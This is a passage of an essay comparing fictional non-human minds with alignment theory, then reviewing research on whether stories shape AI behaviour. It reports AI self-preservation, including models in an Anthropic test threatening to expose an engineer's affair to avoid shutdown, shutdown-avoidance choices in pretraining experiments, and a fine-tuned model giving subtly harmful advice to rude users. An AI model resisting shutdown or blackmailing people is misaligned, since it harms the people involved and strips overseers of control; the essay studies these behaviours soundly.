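Novelists and screenwriters imagined minds without a single body or location long before language models existed. Like alignment theorists, they couldn't observe such a mind and had to start from what they knew about people. Six works whose writers tried hard to avoid human assumptions show which human traits are easy to drop and which tend to come back. Three are about aliens rather than AI, but their writers faced the same problem. All six are unusually strange, so they probably make fictional minds look less human than they usually are.

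### Two minds that Lem left unexplained

In Stanisław Lem's novel *Solaris* (1961), an ocean that seems to be alive covers almost all of a planet. It steadies the planet's orbit around two suns and builds enormous structures out of its own substance. Scientists have catalogued these structures for generations without learning what they are for. After researchers on a station above the ocean bombard it with X-rays, a living visitor appears to each of them. The psychologist Kris Kelvin wakes to find a copy of Harey, a woman he loved who had killed herself. He never learns whether she is a gift, a punishment or an instrument for studying him, or whether the ocean had any purpose in creating her.

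In *Solaris*, Lem gives the ocean no face, speech or recognisable motive. The human psychology in the book belongs to the scientists and to Harey, whom the ocean seems to have made from Kelvin's memories. Another scientist, Snaut, tells Kelvin that people who travel into space want mirrors rather than other worlds. Lem remarked that he hadn't called the book *Love in Outer Space* after reading reviews that treated Steven Soderbergh's 2002 film adaptation as a romance.

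An investigator could still learn something about the ocean from its behavior. If the ocean corrected the planet's orbit after every disturbance, it would have a goal in the same minimal sense as a phone's navigation program, even if nobody could say why it had that goal.

The computer in Lem's *Golem XIV* (1981), by contrast, talks at great length. American engineers build it to plan wars, but it loses interest in strategy and lectures on philosophy instead. According to the book's fictional foreword, Golem has no personality or feelings of its own, but it imitates both because people understand it better that way. Lem wrote this decades before chatbots with personas, whose warm manner may also be there for the listener's benefit. Golem does have one familiar trait, an urge to know more and become more intelligent. Eventually it stops talking, and the people around it can only guess why.

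### One mind in many places

In Vernor Vinge's *A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992), the Tines are doglike creatures that live in packs, usually of four to eight, and each pack is one person. A member alone has little more intelligence than an animal. Members exchange thoughts as sounds, so packs normally keep their distance to avoid drowning out each other's thoughts. When a member dies, the pack can take in a new one, which may change the pack's character. A ruler called Woodcarver has kept much the same character for centuries by breeding replacements from her own members, but the inbreeding is starting to harm her.

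Vinge carefully works out how a pack's limits depend on how far its thoughts can travel. When the Tines get radios, a single pack can think while its members are far apart. An investigator could test a claim like this by cutting the connection, as the factory's staff would do by closing the notice board. But the packs' motives are still familiar human ones, since they scheme, make friends, fear death and want to rule their neighbours.

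In Ann Leckie's *Ancillary Justice* (2013), a mind with many bodies stays unified only while they can communicate and agree. The narrator was once a warship, the *Justice of Toren*, whose AI controlled thousands of human bodies. In scenes set before the ship's destruction, the narrator reports what several bodies are seeing and doing at the same moment, and calls all of them "I". When someone jams the signals between them, the twenty bodies of one unit suddenly find themselves separate. The empire's ruler, Anaander Mianaai, also has many bodies, which have split into factions secretly at war with one another.

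The ship also has strong feelings. It loves one of its officers, and after Mianaai makes it kill her, its last surviving body spends years seeking revenge. Leckie's reason for the feelings is that a ship without them would get stuck on small decisions, endlessly comparing things that hardly matter. This is a reasonable argument that a mind needs some quick way to rank its options, but it doesn't show that the mind has to feel anything when it does so, or that it would feel love and grief.

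In Spike Jonze's film *Her* (2013), a lonely man named Theodore falls in love with Samantha, an operating system he knows only as a voice. At first she longs for a body, but later she says she is glad not to have one, because a body would tie her to one place and eventually die. When Theodore then asks whether she talks to anyone else, she says she is talking to 8,316 others and is in love with 641 of them.

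*Her* drops the assumption that a mind can attend to only one person at a time, but still assumes that a single Samantha has all these conversations. On Chalmers's thread view, each of the 8,317 conversations could have its own AI, and the one talking to Theodore might love only him. The film rules this out by making Samantha aware of her other conversations, which today's chatbots generally aren't unless someone connects their conversations. It also gives her a human wish to grow and be free, and in the end she and the other operating systems leave their users.

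### The Borg get a queen

The Borg, the best-known collective mind on television, became more human with each major appearance. They first appeared in "Q Who", a 1989 episode of *Star Trek: The Next Generation*. In that episode, their cyborg drones have no names or leader and ignore the humans who board their ship. They want the *Enterprise* for its technology and seem to feel nothing about its crew.

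In 1990 the Borg made the ship's captain, Jean-Luc Picard, their spokesman, which gave them an individual face. Two years later, in "I, Borg", a drone cut off from the collective acquired a name, Hugh, and made a friend. In their first draft of the film *Star Trek: First Contact* (1996), Brannon Braga and Ronald D. Moore tried to keep the Borg as a mindless collective. Jonathan Dolgen, the head of Paramount, thought the script wasn't dramatic enough and suggested an individual villain the other characters could interact with, which led to the creation of the Borg Queen.

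The Borg Queen denies that she commands the collective and says she *is* the collective. But she flirts, bargains and loses her temper. She grafts human skin onto the android Data, who has always wanted to be more human, to persuade him to give her control of the ship's computer. The Borg of 1989 had no individual character who could have played this scene.

### Why stories pull towards the human

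Dolgen's complaint would apply to most stories about strange minds. Readers need a point of view to follow, and one that takes in thousands of places at once is hard to follow. Leckie manages to write some scenes from such a point of view, but her narrator tells the story after losing every body except one. *Solaris* avoids the problem by having Kelvin narrate. Readers also look for a face and an understandable motive, and a plot needs a conflict that someone could win or lose. *Golem XIV*, which has hardly any plot, does without most of this.

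Films have a further problem, which is that an AI character played by an actor on screen has a human body. A Royal Society report on AI narratives, based on four workshops held in 2017 and 2018, lists a focus on embodiment and a tendency towards utopian or dystopian extremes among the features that common stories about AI share.

The need for conflict also affects which events a story contains. *From Homer to HAL*, a University of Cambridge article about research on AI narratives, quotes the literary scholar Kanta Dihal on Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, which are meant to stop his fictional robots from harming people. She calls the laws a storytelling device, since Asimov's plots depend on them going wrong, and finds it slightly terrifying that a US Navy report referred to them. An ordering system that bought bolts correctly for 20 years would give a novel no conflict, so the number of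 fictional machines that rebel doesn't show how often real ones will.

The same article quotes Beth Singler, who made a documentary about whether robots should feel pain, as saying that dystopia is the big problem with AI in fiction. But she also predicts that a superior AI would break laws "like us", because that is what we do. Her prediction assumes that the AI would be like a human. An AI might break a law because the law blocked its goal or because it had misread the law, and neither would make it resemble a human lawbreaker.

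### Hopes and fears in 300 works

Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal, in *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality*, surveyed 300 fictional and non-fictional works and sorted what people hope and fear from AI into four pairs:

| Hope | Matching fear |
|---|---|
| Immortality: much longer lives | Inhumanity: losing one's identity |
| Ease: a life free of work | Obsolescence: becoming redundant |
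| Gratification: AI fulfils one's desires | Alienation: people become redundant to each other |
| Dominance: power over others | Uprising: AI turns against people |

Each hope can turn into its corresponding fear if people don't control the machine. For instance, a machine that does all the work offers ease to people who control it but may make them obsolete if they don't.

All eight categories are about what happens to people, and only an uprising clearly requires a machine with goals of its own. A factory could make its workers redundant with machines that have no goals. Many of these stories are really about people, which may be another reason fictional AI seems so human. But the survey doesn't establish how often fictional machines fear death or want freedom, because it categorises people's hopes and fears rather than the machines' psychology.

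### Comparing the assumptions

Alignment theorists don't need a face or a plot, and they have removed many of the traits that storytellers keep. Their examples make assumptions of their own:

| Subject | Usual assumption in fiction | Usual assumption in alignment theory | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location | The mind has a body, a ship or at least a voice | It can run on any suitable hardware and copy itself | Tines with radios can think across long distances; Omohundro's chess player is a robot |
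| Unity | One self, however many bodies it has | One agent with one lasting goal | Mianaai's bodies fight one another; Drexler proposed many separate services |
| Self-preservation | It fears death | Staying in existence helps with most goals | The Borg treat drones as expendable; Bostrom describes goals that survival wouldn't serve |
| Emotion | It feels love, anger or loneliness | Emotion is left out, because planning doesn't require it | Golem only imitates feelings; Sarma and Hay suggest building in mammalian emotions |
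| Freedom or power | It wants to escape or to rule | Power is useful for almost any goal | Golem gives up war for philosophy; Carlsmith wants systems that refuse chances to seize power |
| Readability of motives | It explains itself | Many goals fit the same behaviour, and a system may hide its own | The ocean in *Solaris* explains nothing; theorists' examples usually state the goal in advance |

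Fiction tends to put human feelings into strange bodies, whereas alignment theory tends to remove the feelings and keep a single rational planner. That planner is also based on an idealised person, since expected utility theory began as an account of how a rational person would choose.

Bostrom can say what his paperclip-making agent will do with spare resources because he chose its goal. This is a legitimate way to work out what follows from a goal, but anyone who gets used to such examples may expect a real system to have a goal that one sentence could describe. Many language models don't even keep the same preferences from one writing task to the next.

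The two habits would lead people to different mistakes at the factory. Someone who had read a lot of novels might look for signs that the copies resent their work, while someone who had read a lot of alignment theory might look for one buyer that wants a low total bill. Both might miss a preference for cheap suppliers that belongs to the group but to no single copy, like an ant colony's preference for short routes.

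Alignment theorists' assumption that AIs will plan is better justified than fiction writers' assumption that they will be lonely. Training on long tasks gives some reason to expect planning, and there is no comparable reason to expect loneliness. Planning is also easier to test for.

### Do stories about AI change AI?

A language model may learn from these stories directly. If its training data include many stories about machines that lie and fight for survival, the model might behave like those machines when it plays the part of an AI assistant. In 2025 the AI safety researcher Alex Turner called this possibility self-fulfilling misalignment.

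*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) discusses an Anthropic test in which an AI agent reads emails revealing that an engineer plans to shut it down and is having an affair. Some models threatened to expose the affair. The researchers suspect that Claude's later training had taught it how to behave in chats but had included too little about acting as an agent. Claude therefore treated the test as the start of a dramatic story and did what it had learned to expect of an AI in one, most likely from science fiction. In a related test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, which fits this explanation, although the rate was still high under its own name.

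Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested the wider idea by training models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights. The models had the same design but read different text about AI:

1. One model read ordinary web text.
2. For another, a filter removed most documents about AI, including both technical writing and mentions of villains such as HAL 9000, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*.
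3. Two more models read the ordinary text plus millions of artificial documents, which made up about 1% of the total. In one set the AI systems behaved badly in risky situations, and in the other they behaved well. The documents included research papers, news articles, passages of science fiction and film summaries.
4. The researchers gave every model 4,174 questions, each describing a situation and offering one acceptable action and one misaligned action, such as avoiding shutdown. Some questions came from articles and had matching artificial documents. Others came from textbooks and had none.
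5. They then gave all the models the same further training as assistants and tested them again.

The figures are the percentages of misaligned choices:

| What the model read about AI | Article questions | Textbook questions | Article questions after assistant training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% | 34% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% | 28% |
| Bad examples added | 51% | 40% | 21% |
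| Good examples added | 9% | 6% | 9% |

(For the last column, the researchers told the models to be helpful, honest and harmless.)

The good examples had by far the largest effect, which extended to situations that the added documents didn't cover. The bad examples had a small effect that didn't extend to the textbook questions. After assistant training, the model trained on the bad examples did better than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for later training to correct. Timing also mattered. When the bad examples came only near the end of the original training, the rate after assistant training was about 42%. The claim that training on stories about evil machines makes a model evil is therefore at best incomplete.

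The models were small and answered multiple-choice questions, and the researchers had the resources for only one training run per mix. The experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of fiction, because much of the text that the filter removed was factual. Some of the writing about dangerous AI on the web comes from alignment researchers, so the training data for language models also includes descriptions of alignment theory's rational planner.

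Tice and colleagues also tested fiction separately. In one version, they added 5,219 out-of-copyright stories rewritten to include a kind AI, such as a *Huckleberry Finn* in which Huck has a cheerful and loyal AI companion. In another, they added 28,872 stories about a virtuous being with an invented label. Both sets were much less effective than the documents about risky situations. Too much of the stories may have been plot and scenery, or the models may have been too small to apply a lesson about friendship to a question about shutdown. The more direct documents also had an advantage because they resembled the test questions.

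Stories worked better at Anthropic, where Kutasov and colleagues wrote about 12,000 in which AI characters behave well, explain their reasons and handle difficult conversations calmly. Few involved blackmail. Adding them to other documents about how Claude should behave reduced blackmail and other misconduct in the tests by a factor of 1.3 to 3. With a large set of such documents and stories, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. The researchers aren't sure which features of the stories matter, and they tested only Anthropic's models. Their results show that stories about well-behaved AIs can help, but this doesn't prove that stories about badly behaved ones caused the problem. None of these experiments removed science fiction while leaving everything else in place.

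### Stories without any AI in them

A model can also pick up traits from human characters. *Story Imprinting* (2026) describes fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 6,000 short stories in which one person asks another for advice. In 100 of them, the adviser is helpful until the other person becomes insulting, and then gives subtly harmful advice while remaining friendly. Another model then played a user asking the fine-tuned model for help with medicine, cooking, home safety and other matters. The fine-tuned model gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations when the user was rude and in none when the user stayed polite. A model trained only on harmless stories gave harmful advice to rude users 0.9% of the time.

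Preferences transferred too, even when no character stated them. In another set of stories, helpers gave good advice about spreadsheets while their body language suggested they disliked the work. After training on these stories, Kimi-K2.6 chose a spreadsheet task over an emotional support task 16% of the time. The figure was 66% after training on stories in which the helpers seemed to enjoy spreadsheets, and 43% after training on stories that gave no hint either way.

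The assistant also learned more from characters who resembled it. In one experiment, helpful characters started talking about bees whenever someone told them not to do something, while dismissive characters started talking about crows. In the same situation, the retrained assistant brought up the helpful characters' topic about 50% of the time, but the dismissive characters' topic only about 10% of the time. When the researchers instructed the model to be dismissive, the pattern reversed.

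*Story Imprinting* used thousands of artificial stories that repeated the same trait, so an ordinary novel would presumably have a much weaker effect. But the results make it hard to attribute a model's human-like behaviour only to fictional robots. *Generative AI & Fictionality* (2026), which examined the training data of the early language model BERT, also found that fiction in the data significantly affects how such models generate characters. If a model has learned to be an assistant partly from helpful people in stories, some human assumptions about it may be right. That would be a result of its training, so the same assumptions might fail for a system with a different history.

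Anthropic's researchers deliberately gave the AI characters in their stories healthy human habits, such as setting boundaries and managing self-criticism. Investigators who find these habits in Claude can't treat them as evidence that minds in general share them, because Claude's developers put them there.

### A closure notice at the factory

Suppose a copy at the factory learns that it will be shut down and writes, "Please don't switch me off. I'm afraid." HAL 9000 also says he is afraid as an astronaut disconnects him, and a model could have learned such lines from many other fictional machines. The staff still have to find out whether the copy will act to stay on.

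The staff could announce the closure in three ways: a routine maintenance ticket, a chain of emails in which a manager with a guilty secret plans to shut the copy down overnight, and the same emails with an unfamiliar name for the copy. Each version should offer the same opportunity to resist, such as permission to cancel the closure. If the copy resists only in the dramatic versions, its behaviour probably depends on what it expects from stories, and its response to the maintenance ticket will better predict how it handles a routine closure. If it resists in all three, the staff have a stronger reason to look for a goal that closure would frustrate. Resistance would be dangerous in either case, because a copy that treats a real closure as fiction can still cancel it.
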